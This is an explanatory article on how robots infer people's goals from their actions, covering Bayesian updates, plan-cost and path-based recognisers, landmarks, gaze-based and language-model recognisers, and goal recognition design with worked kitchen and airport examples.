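# Recognising people's goals and designing environments and interactions for human-robot collaboration

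## What does it mean for a machine to recognise a goal?

Goal recognition is the problem of working out what a person or machine is trying to achieve from their actions so far. Robots that share tasks with people face this problem constantly, because they have to choose their next move before the person has finished, and often before the person has explained anything.

A person in a kitchen fetches a frying pan and puts it on the stove. A robot by the shelves could bring flour, cheese or an onion, but which of these would help depends on what dish the person is making, and they haven't said yet.

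An activity is what a person is doing right now, such as carrying a pan. The plan is the sequence of steps that the activity belongs to (heat the pan, beat the eggs, grate the cheese, fold), and the goal is the intended result, an omelette. *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, a review of the field, matches each of these to a separate computing task. Activity recognition takes raw signals, such as video or accelerometer readings, and labels segments of them. Goal recognition usually starts from those labels, often together with a list of possible goals, and returns either the goal that best explains them or a probability for each goal. Plan recognition returns both the goal and the steps, including those already taken and those still to come.

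Goals are nested, so the same action can be both a goal and a step towards a larger one. In the review's example, going to the bakery is a step towards getting bread, but it is a goal for someone just leaving the house. Likewise, fetching the pan is a goal for someone opening the cupboard, and making the omelette may be a step towards feeding children before school. A designer has to pick the level at which the robot's help would be useful.

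Researchers do not always distinguish between "goal" and "plan". In *What's the Context?*, a survey of the assumptions behind goal recognition, Masters and Vered (2021) point out that a founding paper called "Plan Recognition as Planning" is about goals. They want to keep the distinction because knowing someone's plan means knowing their goal, but knowing the goal does not always reveal the plan. A robot may recognise that a person is making pancakes but still be unable to predict whether they will want the milk or the whisk next.

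### Environment, actor and observer

*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2020) divides every recognition problem into an environment, an actor and an observer. The environment covers the starting situation, the available actions and the goals someone could pursue there. The actor is the person or machine whose goal is in question, and its description has to specify which routes to a goal it would take, for example only the most efficient ones or roundabout ones too. The observer is the person or system that watches the actor and infers the goal, and its description has to include what its sensors pick up.

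Candidate goals are the goals that the observer considers possible. In the cooking experiments in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), the robot starts with a list of up to 30 meals and has to find out which one the person is making. The person's meal is always on the list, and the person never switches to another. Real cooks may make a meal that isn't on the list or switch partway through. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) deals with dishes that are new to the robot, and *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) deals with people who abandon one of 30 recipes midway for another, which makes 870 possible switches.

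A robot's observations can fall short in several ways that are easy to confuse. Under full observation, the robot sees the whole relevant state of the kitchen. Under partial observation, it may see a hand go into a cupboard but not what comes out. Masters and Vered distinguish this from missing observations, where the robot misses a whole step because it was facing the other way. They also distinguish noise from inefficiency. A camera that mistakes a saucepan for a frying pan introduces noise, because the robot records something that never happened. A cook who takes out the saucepan, changes her mind and puts it back is acting inefficiently, but the robot's record of her actions is accurate. A method built to tolerate one of these won't necessarily tolerate the other.

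Keren and colleagues note that, with full observation, a goal stays unclear only while the behaviour fits more than one goal. With partial observation, it can also stay unclear because the observer missed an action that only one goal would explain.

### Belief, and one update in numbers

An observer that cannot be sure keeps a belief: a probability for each candidate goal. Bayes' rule changes the belief after every observed action. Writing *b* for the belief, *g* for a goal, *a* for the action just seen and *s* for the situation in which the person took it, the rule is

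$$b_{\text{new}}(g) = \frac{P(a \mid s, g)\; b_{\text{old}}(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid s, g')\; b_{\text{old}}(g')}$$

The machine multiplies the previous probability of each goal by the probability that someone with that goal would have taken the observed action, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose a cook is making an omelette, pancakes or soup, and the robot has no reason to favour any of them, so each starts with a probability of 1/3. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the probability of the cook fetching the frying pan at this point is 0.6 for an omelette, 0.6 for pancakes and 0.1 for soup, since a few people fry the onions first. Multiplying each of these by 1/3 gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.033, and dividing by their sum, 0.433, gives 46% for omelette, 46% for pancakes and 8% for soup. Seeing the cook fetch the pan therefore makes soup unlikely but doesn't help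 the robot tell whether the cook is making an omelette or pancakes.

To estimate how likely an action is given each goal, Ghose and colleagues store several ways of reaching each goal and average over them. If six of ten stored ways of making an omelette began with the pan, the chance that someone making an omelette would start with the pan would be 0.6. Other systems use planning software to work out how efficient the action would be as a step towards each goal.

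The starting beliefs matter too. Masters and Vered found that papers often set them equal for simplicity and leave it unclear whether the method works when they are unequal. If this household has pancakes three mornings in five and each of the other two dishes one morning in five, the probability of pancakes given the same pan is 72%. Almost all of the lead pancakes have over the other dishes comes from the household's habits rather than the pan.

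Rescaling makes the beliefs add up to 100% even when the person's actual goal is not on the list. If the person is making French toast, for example, the robot will still divide all its belief among omelette, pancakes and soup, and may become almost certain of one of them.

### Actors who ignore, help or mislead the observer

The chances in the update describe how a person with a given goal behaves, which depends on whether the person knows about the observer and cares. In keyhole recognition, the person is unaware of the observer or unaffected by it. In intended recognition, the person cooperates and tries to make the goal plain, while a deceptive person tries to hide it. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, traces the terms "keyhole" and "intended" to work by Cohen and colleagues in 1981, and finds that the vast majority of current methods assume the keyhole case.

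Suppose the cook is making surprise pancakes and wants an onlooker to expect an omelette, so she gets out the cheese first. If the robot gives this action a probability of 0.3 for an omelette and 0.01 for pancakes, its update multiplies the odds of an omelette over pancakes by thirty. The arithmetic is correct, but the probabilities assume that the cook isn't trying to mislead anyone. A cook who is trying to help causes a much smaller error. She might hold up the flour before she needs it, and a keyhole observer would treat this as an oddly early step. It would miss some of the hint but still shift its belief towards the right goal.

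Masters and Vered explain that the failure arises because observers usually judge whether an actor is behaving sensibly by how they themselves would weigh each action. The secretive cook considers the detour worthwhile, but to an observer that puts no value on secrecy, it looks either irrational or like an efficient start on some other dish. In an example from Keren and colleagues, travellers enter an airport hall and head for domestic or international gates. A fountain at the entrance forces anyone taking the shortest route to turn left or right at once, which reveals their destination. A traveller bound for the domestic gates who is willing to take four extra steps can hide that goal by walking all the way to the international gates first.

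Most people working beside a robot don't want to deceive it, but they are aware of it. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) nevertheless models people as oblivious to the machine helping them. In one of its experiments, a computer game in which an assistant opened doors for the player, some players kept to a fixed path whatever the assistant did, while others were more flexible. The keyhole assumption is probably safe enough for players who keep to a fixed path. It is less safe for people who wait to see what the machine will do, because their pauses and changes of route are partly responses to the machine and so are weaker evidence of their goal.

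### Two models of deciding step by step

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of acting in stages when actions may not have their intended effect. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, a cost and the probability of each possible next state. In a second game that Fern and colleagues built, a simulated kitchen with eight recipes, a state records where each ingredient is, whether it is mixed or heated, and which shelf door is open. The actions include opening a door, fetching, pouring, mixing and baking, and every action except pouring costs one unit. Solving the model means finding a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state, that minimises the expected total cost. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the cook reached it. The order of steps matters in a recipe, so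 Fern and colleagues had to include the history of actions in the state.

In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the decision-maker cannot see the whole state and has to act on a belief about it. Any part of the state may be hidden in a general POMDP, but Fern and colleagues hide only the person's goal and call the result a hidden-goal Markov decision process. In a kitchen with eight possible recipes, for example, the robot could be in any of eight states that look identical and differ only in which recipe the person is making. Each thing the person does updates the robot's belief, and the robot then looks for the action with the lowest expected cost given that belief. Doing nothing is always an option, and it is often the best one when the belief is spread evenly across the goals. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) also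 treats the goal as the only hidden part of the state, for robots that a person partly steers. *NOPA* (2023), a home assistant, does the same, though its definition allows the goal to change along the way.

Fern and colleagues proved that even when only the goal is hidden and every action in the kitchen has a certain outcome, finding the best policy is, in the worst case, as hard as for POMDPs in general. Practical systems therefore approximate. Twelve computer science graduate students played the kitchen game with two approximate assistants, which cut the number of actions a player had to take by about 54% and 64%. These savings were measured against the fewest actions a player could have taken alone, so they may be understated for ordinary players. The assistant with the larger saving acted sooner, while the other tended to wait until most of the probability was on one dish. The study was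 small and took place on a screen, so the assistants' mistakes could not injure anyone.

### Why the first steps say so little

Different goals often begin in the same way. Ghose and colleagues mention chairs and stools, which are assembled in similar steps, and pancakes and muffins, which both start with a batter. More careful calculation doesn't remove this ambiguity. In the earlier example, the cook with the pan might next take out eggs, which has a probability of 0.5 if she is making an omelette, 0.5 if she is making pancakes and 0.05 if she is making soup. Omelette and pancakes are now just under 50% likely each. The robot has correctly identified two actions and still can't tell which of the two dishes she is making. If she then fetches flour (0.6 for pancakes, 0.02 for an omelette, 0.1 for soup), the probability of pancakes rises to about 96%, but by then she has already done the job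 the robot could have done for her.

How much this matters depends on the task. Fern and colleagues built their methods on the expectation that people's goals would become clear quickly in many settings, even if the assistant only watched. Ghose and colleagues hold that when goals overlap, a robot that only watches stays uncertain for a large part of the interaction. I don't think these views flatly contradict each other, because the number of dishes and the overlap between them vary between kitchens, and Fern and colleagues allow that some goals stay hidden for longer.

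A designer can improve the robot's inference with better estimates of how people pursue each goal, or with evidence the robot now ignores, such as the time of day. The designer can also change the setting beforehand. If the omelette pan and the pancake griddle hang on opposite walls, the first step towards each dish is already different. Worst-case distinctiveness, the furthest an actor can get before the goal must become clear, measures how much such a change helps. Another option is to make the robot's own movements easier to read, so that a cook who sees early that the arm is heading for the flour can stop it or leave that job to it. The robot can also help while it is still unsure of the goal, by bringing the eggs that both dishes need.

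A robot can also ask people about their goals. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* opens with a person who asks for a quick Italian dinner and boils water. The robot fetches pasta based on those two clues, and asks whether the sauce should be red or white only once the pasta is in the pot. Even if a person states their goal at the outset, the robot may still lack details it needs. In an example from Ghose and colleagues, someone who says they want oatmeal has not said whether to use milk or water, which toppings to prepare or in what order to work. The robot could ask about each, but every question returns some of the work to the person, and answering can be hard for someone who has a disability or is already in another conversation.

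## How does a system infer a goal from what someone does?

A system can use Bayes' rule to form a belief about a person's goal from an observed action, but it first needs to know how probable that action would be under each candidate goal. Goal-recognition methods differ mainly in where they get those probabilities.

### Plan libraries

The oldest approach is to write the plans down in advance. A plan library stores the sequences of actions that lead to each goal, and the observer looks for the stored sequence that best fits what it has seen. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) traces the first formal version to Kautz and Allen in 1986. That method looked for the smallest set of plans that covered all the observations. It could not express uncertainty, such as a cook being more likely to be making an omelette than pancakes, and probabilistic versions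 soon followed.

A library is easy to inspect and quick to search while it is small, but it grows fast. If a recipe needs five ingredients and the cook can fetch them in any order, the library has to store 120 orders. With ten ingredients, it has to store more than 3.6 million. Movement creates the same problem. Masters and Sardina's *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017) gives an example of a walker on an 11-by-11 grid who can reach a goal 15 steps away by 3,003 equally short routes.

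The library's writer will therefore leave out some plans, and a cook who does something sensible but unlisted will match no plan, or match one for the wrong dish. People also pursue two goals at once, such as making coffee while an omelette sets, and it isn't obvious how to combine the stored plans for each. Plan libraries are still used, though. Ghose and colleagues average over stored ways of cooking each meal, which amount to a small library.

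### Comparing the costs of two plans

In 2009 Ramírez and Geffner proposed generating plans when they are needed. Their observer has a model of the domain, which lists what each action requires and changes, and a planner, a program that searches for an efficient sequence of actions leading to a goal. The 2009 version kept a goal only if one of its optimal plans contained the observed actions, so one unnecessary action could rule out every candidate. Their 2010 paper, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, instead gave each candidate goal a probability.

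For each candidate goal, the planner finds two plans. The first is the optimal plan that reaches the goal and includes the observed actions in order. Other actions may come in between, so the method still works if the observer missed some steps. The second is the optimal plan that reaches the goal without containing that sequence. An ordinary planner can find both because Ramírez and Geffner add a marker to the model that switches on only after all the observed actions have occurred in order. The first plan must end with the marker on and the second with it off.

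Subtracting the second cost from the first gives the cost difference *D*. It is negative when avoiding the observed actions would have made the goal more expensive, and positive when the observed actions are a detour. Ramírez and Geffner assume that a person with goal *g* is exponentially less likely to behave in a way that costs more, which gives the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{observed} \mid g)}{P(\text{not observed} \mid g)} = e^{-\beta D(g)}$$

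Because the two probabilities on the left add up to one, it follows that

$$P(\text{observed} \mid g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta D(g)}}$$

The positive number β sets how strongly costs influence the person's choices. The model treats the person as noisily rational, meaning that they usually take lower-cost ways to the goal but sometimes don't.

Suppose a cook who is making either pancakes or an omelette fetches flour. Pancakes take eight steps with the flour and ten without it, because she would have to grind oats instead, so *D* is −2. An omelette takes six steps, or eight if she fetches flour she doesn't need, so *D* is +2. With β = 1, the likelihood of fetching flour is 1/(1 + e⁻²), about 0.88, for pancakes and 1/(1 + e²), about 0.12, for an omelette. If both dishes were equally probable beforehand, the probability of pancakes is now 0.88/(0.88 + 0.12), or 0.88. The two likelihoods add up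 to one here only because the two values of *D* are equal in size and opposite in sign.

A smaller β makes the same flour weaker evidence for pancakes. The probability of pancakes falls to 0.73 with β = 0.5 and to 0.55 with β = 0.1, and it approaches the starting value of one half as β approaches zero. Low values suit an actor who often takes unnecessary steps, but the observer then needs to see many more actions before it can settle on a goal. The developer has to choose β, and the code that Ramírez and Geffner released used 1.

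Ramírez and Geffner reject the seemingly simpler comparison, between the first plan and the optimal plan of any kind, because it discards evidence. In their example, a walker starts by going straight up a grid, with one goal directly ahead and others to the left and right. Going up is on a shortest route to every goal, so it doesn't lengthen the trip to any of them, but only the goal directly ahead can't be reached as quickly any other way. In the version that Masters and Sardina work through, reaching that goal takes 10 steps by the observed route and 12 by the shortest alternative, so *D* is −2, while *D* is 0 for the goals at the sides. With β = 1 and equal priors, the goal ahead has a probability of 47% and the other two 27% each.

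The method doesn't account for how many plans fit the observations. It compares only the best plan that fits them with the best plan that doesn't. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one contains the observed action, *D* is 0 and the likelihood is one half, although counting the plans would give one quarter.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six simulated domains, with 15 problems in each condition and between 10% and 100% of the actor's actions visible. In one domain, a kitchen, the observer had to infer whether someone was making breakfast, lunch or dinner from the objects they took and the appliances they used. With 30% of the actions visible, the true meal was among the top-ranked goals in 93% of problems. A planner that guaranteed optimal plans needed about 145 seconds per problem, while a greedy planner that stopped at the first plan it found did equally well in 0.7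 seconds.

The greedy planner was less successful in a harder domain. In a puzzle where six lettered blocks had to spell one of 20 words, each recognition problem meant solving 40 planning problems. With half the actions visible, the exact planner always ranked the true word at the top but took almost 24 minutes. The greedy one took 53 seconds and succeeded 54% of the time. Computers are faster now than in 2010, but a robot would have to repeat the whole calculation after every new action. The observed actions also came from planners rather than people, so the results don't show how well the cost model fits people.

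### Working out where someone is heading

For a person crossing a room, or a hand crossing a table, the calculation becomes much lighter. Masters and Sardina replace the plan that avoids the observations with the cheapest direct route from the start:

$$D(g) = \text{path so far} + \text{cheapest completion} - \text{cheapest direct route}$$

This is the length of the detour the person has made if *g* really is the destination. Masters and Sardina prove that it equals Ramírez and Geffner's cost difference except when every cheapest route to the goal passes through the observed points, as it does for the goal directly ahead in the grid example. They kept the S-shaped likelihood from the original method. In a later paper, Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, argue for a plain exponential, which gives the probability of a goal after a partial path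 as

$$P(g \mid \text{path}) = \frac{P(g)\, e^{-\beta D(g)}}{\sum_{g'} P(g')\, e^{-\beta D(g')}}$$

A worker starts 10 metres from both shelf A and shelf B. After walking 4 metres, she is 6.5 metres from A and 8 metres from B. Her detour is 0.5 metres if she is going to A (4 + 6.5 − 10) and 2 metres if she is going to B. With β = 1 and equal priors, the exponentials are 0.61 for A and 0.14 for B, so the probability that she is going to A is 82%.

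The 4 metres she has already walked appear in both detours, so they cannot affect which is smaller. This is the core of Masters and Sardina's result that, in path planning, the start and the current position are enough to rank the goals, whatever route the person took between them. The probabilities, however, can also depend on the distance walked. With the S-shaped likelihood, A has 76% if the observer includes the 4 metres and 52% if the observer leaves them out. With the plain exponential, the common term cancels and A has 82% either way. A robot that waits for 80% confidence before it moves would therefore act with the exponential but not with the S-shaped likelihood.

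Masters and Sardina timed the formulas on simulated journeys through maps of connected rooms and game landscapes. In one set of room problems, with the first half of each path visible, the original cost difference formula took about 32 seconds per problem, while each simpler formula took about 2.4 seconds. All the formulas ranked the goals in the same order. If the doors and destinations are fixed, a designer can compute the answers for every position beforehand, so the robot only has to look them up. Airport security staff could use a map of these answers to watch only the places where a particular gate becomes the most likely destination.

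The method needs a map and a known starting point, and it assumes that only distance or travel cost matters. If two travellers enter a terminal by the same door and reach the same spot, it also ranks their possible goals identically, even if one walked straight there and the other crossed the terminal four times for coffee and a newspaper.

### Inverse planning and learning a person's costs

Ramírez and Geffner assume that actions always have their intended effect. Inverse planning, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum developed independently at about the same time, works in a Markov decision process, where a jar may fail to open or a grasp may slip. The observer first computes, for every goal, the expected cost *Q* of each action in each state, provided the person carries on sensibly afterwards. It then scores every step separately:

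$$P(a \mid s, g) \propto e^{-\beta Q_g(s,a)}$$

If reaching a given goal would cost 5 in total through the left door and 6 through the right, then with β = 1 a person with that goal goes left 73% of the time. An observer who sees her go right uses 27% as the likelihood for that goal in Bayes' rule, then moves on to the next step.

This approach uses more of the evidence than one comparison of whole plans, but it takes a lot of computation. Ramírez and Geffner object that the observer has to compute and store a value for every action, state and goal, and needs an unbroken record of the person's actions from the beginning. A kitchen with 20 objects that can each be in one of five places has about 95 trillion arrangements, so a complete table is infeasible.

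Some recent systems have a language model make the predictions instead. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot build something together but look at the target from different sides. For each possible target, the language model generates actions the person might plausibly take, compares them with what the person did and updates the robot's belief. This avoids computing a best policy for every target. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) also has the model propose the hypotheses, which researchers often define by hand. The drawback is that the probabilities depend on the language model's general picture of human behaviour, which may not fit the particular person.

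All these methods assume that the person's costs are known. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates them from the person's behaviour. A typical version describes each route or plan by a few features, such as distance, bending down or passing close to a hot stove, and gives each feature a weight. It then adjusts the weights until they make the person's past behaviour more probable than the alternatives.

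A system can infer the wrong goal if it misjudges which actions a person prefers to avoid. Suppose a worker wants shelf A but dislikes the noisy machine on the 10-metre direct route, so she takes a 13-metre route that passes near shelf B. After 6 metres, she has 7 left to A and 4.5 to B. A system that considers only distance calculates a detour of 3 metres for A and 0.5 for B, and with β = 1 it gives B a probability of 92%. If the system had learned that she never walks past the machine, it would treat the 13-metre route as her shortest acceptable route to A, calculate a detour of zero for A, and give A a probability of 62%.

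Learning those weights requires demonstrations from situations where the goal is known, and the learning program usually has to solve the planning problem again after each adjustment. Even then, different weights may explain the same behaviour. A worker who always takes the long way round may dislike the noise of a machine, enjoy the window or want to pass a colleague's desk, and the system can't tell which from her route alone. The reason matters if someone moves the machine, because she may then change her route if she was avoiding the noise, but would have less reason to if she wanted to pass the window or the desk.

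### Landmarks

An observer can use a model of the domain with less computation by looking for actions that can't be avoided. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) defines a landmark as an action that anyone pursuing a goal must eventually take, whichever plan they follow. Software extracts an approximate list of landmarks for each goal once, before anyone starts acting. During recognition, the observer only has to calculate the share of each goal's landmarks that have already occurred and pick the goal with the highest share. In the paper's tests, this took between 1.7 and 4.5 seconds per problem on average, in domains with up to about 20 candidate goals.

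Counting landmarks is fast but sacrifices some accuracy. Suppose an omelette has three landmarks (heat the pan, take eggs, beat them) and pancakes have five (heat the pan, take eggs, take flour, take milk, mix the batter). Once the cook has heated the pan and taken the eggs, the omelette scores 2/3 and pancakes 2/5, although both dishes require both actions. The method therefore favours the goal with fewer landmarks. It also ignores actions that aren't landmarks, even those that strongly suggest one goal, and its scores aren't probabilities, so a robot can't weigh them against the risk of a mistake.

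Standard tests have also hidden how much a recogniser's accuracy can depend on which plan the actor follows. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) point out that nearly all existing test problems came from planners with similar search methods, and that the tests ignore how differently two actors can reach the same goal. They generated five plans for each goal and ran a leading landmark recogniser on all of them. With half of the actions visible, 90% of the goals it picked were correct if it had to succeed on only one of the five plans, but 54% were correct if it had to succeed on all five. With a tenth of the actions visible, the figures were 57% and 13%. When it saw every action, the variety of plans made almost no difference.

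A robot may misjudge a person's goal in the first minutes of a task, when it has seen little and its help would be most valuable. A recogniser that seems reliable with one cook may also fail with another who does the steps for the same dish in a different order.

### Recognisers trained on examples

A trained recogniser learns how behaviour relates to goals from recorded examples, so it needs no model of the domain. Once trained, it usually infers goals quickly. GRNet, a neural network from 2023, learns from past plans in one domain to predict the goal of a new plan in that domain from only part of the plan. Gusmão and colleagues say such networks are highly accurate but need training data from the domain in which they will be used. For example, a network trained only on people making breakfast would need new data to recognise goals in furniture assembly.

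Training also lets a robot use signals that are hard to describe as planned actions. People often look at an object before they reach for it, so gaze can reveal an intention earlier than the hand does. *Gaze-Guided 3D Hand Motion Prediction for Detecting Intent in Egocentric Grasping Tasks* (2025) uses gaze recorded by eye-tracking glasses, the first part of a hand movement and the positions of nearby objects to predict how the hand will continue to move. *IntentMotion*, a system in *Enhancing Context-Aware Human Motion Prediction for Efficient Robot Handovers* (2025), first classifies the person's intention, then uses it to forecast their motion. The system needs little enough computation to run in real time, but it is designed for handovers, and the paper leaves other kinds of collaboration to future work.

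Gaze and hand motion can also point to different objects. *Towards Cognitive Collaborative Robots* (2025) describes a system by Belcamino that gives each object a gaze score and a hand-motion score, multiplies each score by a weight learned from examples, and adds the results. Suppose someone reaches for a knife while watching a full cup that might spill, and take invented weights of 0.7 for gaze and 0.3 for hand motion. If the cup scores 0.8 for gaze and 0.1 for hand motion, its total is 0.59. If the knife scores 0.2 and 0.9, its total is 0.41. The robot would conclude that the person wants the cup.

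*Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2026) notes that high error rates can make a robot arm handle an object the user never chose, which frustrates people. It also notes that differences between users make intent predictors harder to train.

A useful signal does not automatically make a system pleasant to use. *GEAR* (2025) infers from gaze what a person wants the robot to do. Thirty people completed two assembly tasks with it and with a touchscreen. Gaze reduced their workload, particularly in the more complex assembly, but they rated the two interfaces as similarly usable. Nearly half preferred the touchscreen because they were used to it. The developers expect gaze to do better once people are familiar with it, but a longer study would have to test this.

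### Language models as recognisers

A language model is trained on a lot of text about what people do and why, so it might recognise goals without a planner or training data from the domain. Gusmão and colleagues gave four models the rules of a simulated domain, the starting situation, the candidate goals and a list of observed actions, with no worked examples. Each model had to score every goal and name the most likely ones. The problems came from four domains: stacking blocks, a student's movements on a campus, deliveries by truck, and robots moving containers at a dock. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those named.

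| Recogniser | Correct with 10% of actions visible | Goals named at 10% | Correct with all actions visible | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 1.3 | 99% | about 3 seconds |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 4.9 | 97% | 98–134 seconds |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 4.6 | 79% | 15–17 seconds |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 4.1 | 45% | 9–11 seconds |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 0.1 | 25% | roughly 500 seconds or more |

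GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that ran on the researchers' own computer, seems to beat the landmark method when few actions are visible, but it did so by naming almost five goals at a time. A robot that has to fetch one thing gains little from such a list. If a correct answer among five candidates counts as only a fifth of a success, the landmark method leads by 39% to 28%. When every action is visible, GPT-OSS-20B leads slightly under this stricter scoring, by 94% to 89%.

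GPT-4o made a fair first guess, but its accuracy did not improve with ten times as much evidence. It was always right in the simplest domain, which had two candidate goals, so the difficulty lay in combining many observations. Its explanations often contradicted its scores, for instance when it wrote that no candidate mentioned a block that several of them did mention. Qwen frequently returned no answer.

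Size alone doesn't explain the ranking. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model when the researchers ran the tests, did worse than the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B, possibly because GPT-OSS-20B produced five to ten times as much text per problem. But Qwen produced even more and still failed. The models also weren't told that actions might be missing from the list, and some treated the gaps as contradictions or mistook a half-finished stack of blocks for the final one. Clearer instructions, or a requirement to reason before scoring, might improve the results.

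Inferring a goal from watching a person is harder than inferring it from the tidy lists of actions these models use. Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, asked 348 people to act out scripted situations while wearing camera glasses, and collected 3,477 recordings. A typical goal was to look up whether some packaging could be recycled. Given four possible goals, people identified the right one 93% of the time and the best model did so 84% of the time. When the models had to formulate the goal themselves, they produced a relevant one only 55% of the time.

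Newer models may well do better on both tests. The gap between 84% and 55% is still informative, because a robot in someone's home rarely has a list of four options that includes the right answer. The scripts told participants what to do, which probably made the task easier than it would be in real life, where people hesitate, get interrupted and do several things at once.

### When sensible behaviour points to the wrong goal

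Cost-based methods assume that people prefer to reach their goals with less effort. The parameter β relaxes this assumption, since a noisily rational actor may waste some effort, but Masters and Sardina found that relaxing it can give strange results. In one of their simulations, an actor walks directly towards a goal and then circles back repeatedly to the same spot. This should make an observer less certain of the goal, but with Ramírez and Geffner's formula and β = 0.1, the observer's confidence in it rises from 42% on the first visit to that spot to 48% by the tenth.

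The S-shape of the likelihood causes this. Suppose the detour is 0 for one goal and 2 for another. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.5 and 0.12, and the first goal gets a probability of 81%. Ten pointless steps increase the detours to 10 and 12. Both likelihoods are then tiny, but the first is more than seven times the second, so the first goal's probability rises to 88%. The plain exponential gives 88% in both cases, so the pointless steps at least don't add confidence.

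It doesn't remove any either. In another simulation, the actor zigzags between three goals. With β = 1, the original formula gives the first goal a probability of 97%, then the third goal 98%, and a few moves later the first goal more than 99%. A robot that acted whenever a goal's probability passed 95% would have set off three times, twice towards the first goal and once towards the third.

Masters and Sardina address this by making β depend on how efficient the person has been. For each goal, the observer divides the cost of the best direct plan by the cost of the best plan that includes the observations, then keeps the highest of these ratios. Someone on an efficient path to any of the goals has a ratio of 1, while someone whose actions have doubled the cost of every goal has a ratio of 0.5. β is this highest ratio raised to a power, which is 2 in their examples. On the zigzag path, the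 observer is 98% sure while the actor is walking straight, but by the last point the most likely goal has a probability of only 36%. A low ratio can also be a sign that the person's goal isn't on the list. For example, if the candidates are fried eggs, boiled potatoes and chicken soup, a cook who heats the oven is making no progress towards any of them.

The correction works only when behaviour looks inefficient for every goal, and a habit can look perfectly efficient for the wrong one. Suppose the cook feeds a sourdough starter every morning and then makes her omelette. When she fetches the flour, she is on an optimal path to pancakes, so the ratio is 1, β stays at 1 and the observer gives pancakes the same 88% as before. Mistaking the flour for the salt can have the same effect, though she will probably put it back, and her next actions will count against pancakes. The observer's error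 is harder to detect with the worker who avoids the noisy machine, because each further step along her chosen route brings her closer to the wrong shelf, at least for a while.

Lowering β for everyone would reduce the damage, but it would make the observer slow to recognise the goals of people who are behaving efficiently. Information about the particular person helps more. If the robot has learned that this cook fetches flour on 90% of her omelette mornings and all of her pancake mornings, seeing her fetch flour raises the probability of pancakes only from 50% to 53%, and the robot will wait for a better clue. The robot can learn this only if someone tells it which dish she made on each of those mornings.

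## Can an environment be changed so that goals show earlier?

Goal recognition design changes the setting, usually before anyone starts acting, so that the actions of people with different goals differ sooner. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) gives the example of a smart home for someone with a disability, where moving the furniture could let a system notice earlier that the person is heading for a hot oven.

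### The design problem

Keren and colleagues posed the problem in 2014. They assume that actors always follow an optimal plan for their goal, that every action's outcome is certain, and that the observer sees everything. The designer may only remove actions, for instance by putting up a barrier, and may not make the optimal plan for any goal worse. Within those limits, the designer looks for the lowest worst-case distinctiveness (WCD) and then for the smallest set of removals that achieves it.

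In their 2020 survey, Keren and colleagues describe a more general version. The designer lists the permitted changes, with the effect and cost of each, and sets limits, such as a budget or a cap on how much longer people's routes may become. The designer also chooses a score to improve, usually WCD.

WCD measures how long the plans for two different goals can go on looking the same. With full observation and actions of equal cost,

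$$\text{WCD} = \max_{g \neq g'} \; \max \{\, n : \text{a cheapest plan for } g \text{ and a cheapest plan for } g' \text{ share their first } n \text{ actions} \,\}$$

If actions differ in cost, the designer adds up the costs of the shared actions instead of counting the actions. A WCD of 0 means the first action always reveals the goal.

Once a sequence of actions fits only one goal, any continuation of it fits only that goal too. Every actor's behaviour therefore starts with an ambiguous stretch, which may be empty, and then becomes revealing. An observer that has seen more actions than the WCD knows the goal for certain, if the assumptions hold. This guarantee applies to an observer that rules out goals when the behaviour no longer fits them. Keren and colleagues warn that it doesn't extend to Ramírez and Geffner's probabilities, because there a goal can become the most probable and later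 stop being so.

### The airport hall

The airport hall described earlier can be drawn as a grid of five by five cells, with the entrance in the middle of the bottom row, the domestic gates in the top left corner and the international gates in the top right. Travellers can't move diagonally, so the shortest route to either set of gates takes four steps up and two to the side. Travellers to either set can walk straight up the middle for four steps before they have to turn, so the WCD is 4.

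The WCD describes only the least revealing route, and most travellers would probably reveal their goal sooner. Each gate has 15 shortest routes, and if travellers chose among them at random, they would take 1.3 steps on average before turning.

A single barrier directly in front of the entrance, such as the fountain, makes everyone turn immediately, which cuts the WCD from 4 to 0 and leaves both gates six steps away. It also removes 10 of the 15 shortest routes to each gate. This doesn't break the rule against longer routes, but it could be a problem in a real airport if everyone ended up walking along the same wall.

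In a hall this small, a designer can find the WCD by following every shortest route until it fits only one gate. Larger problems have too many routes for that. The faster method from the 2014 paper uses an ordinary planner to find routes for two imaginary travellers, one bound for each gate. The planner minimises their total number of steps, minus a small discount for every step they take together, so its plan keeps them together for as long as possible. In the airport, the two travellers take 12 steps in total. With a discount of 0.1 per shared step, the lowest total is 11.6, so they must have shared four steps. The discount has to be too small to offset even one extra step, because otherwise the planner might choose a detour to keep them together.

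With more than two goals, the designer repeats this for every pair and takes the highest value, so 20 goals require 190 calculations. In the 2014 tests, this method took an average of 2 seconds on a set of block-stacking problems, compared with 46 seconds for a step-by-step search.

### Relaxing the assumptions

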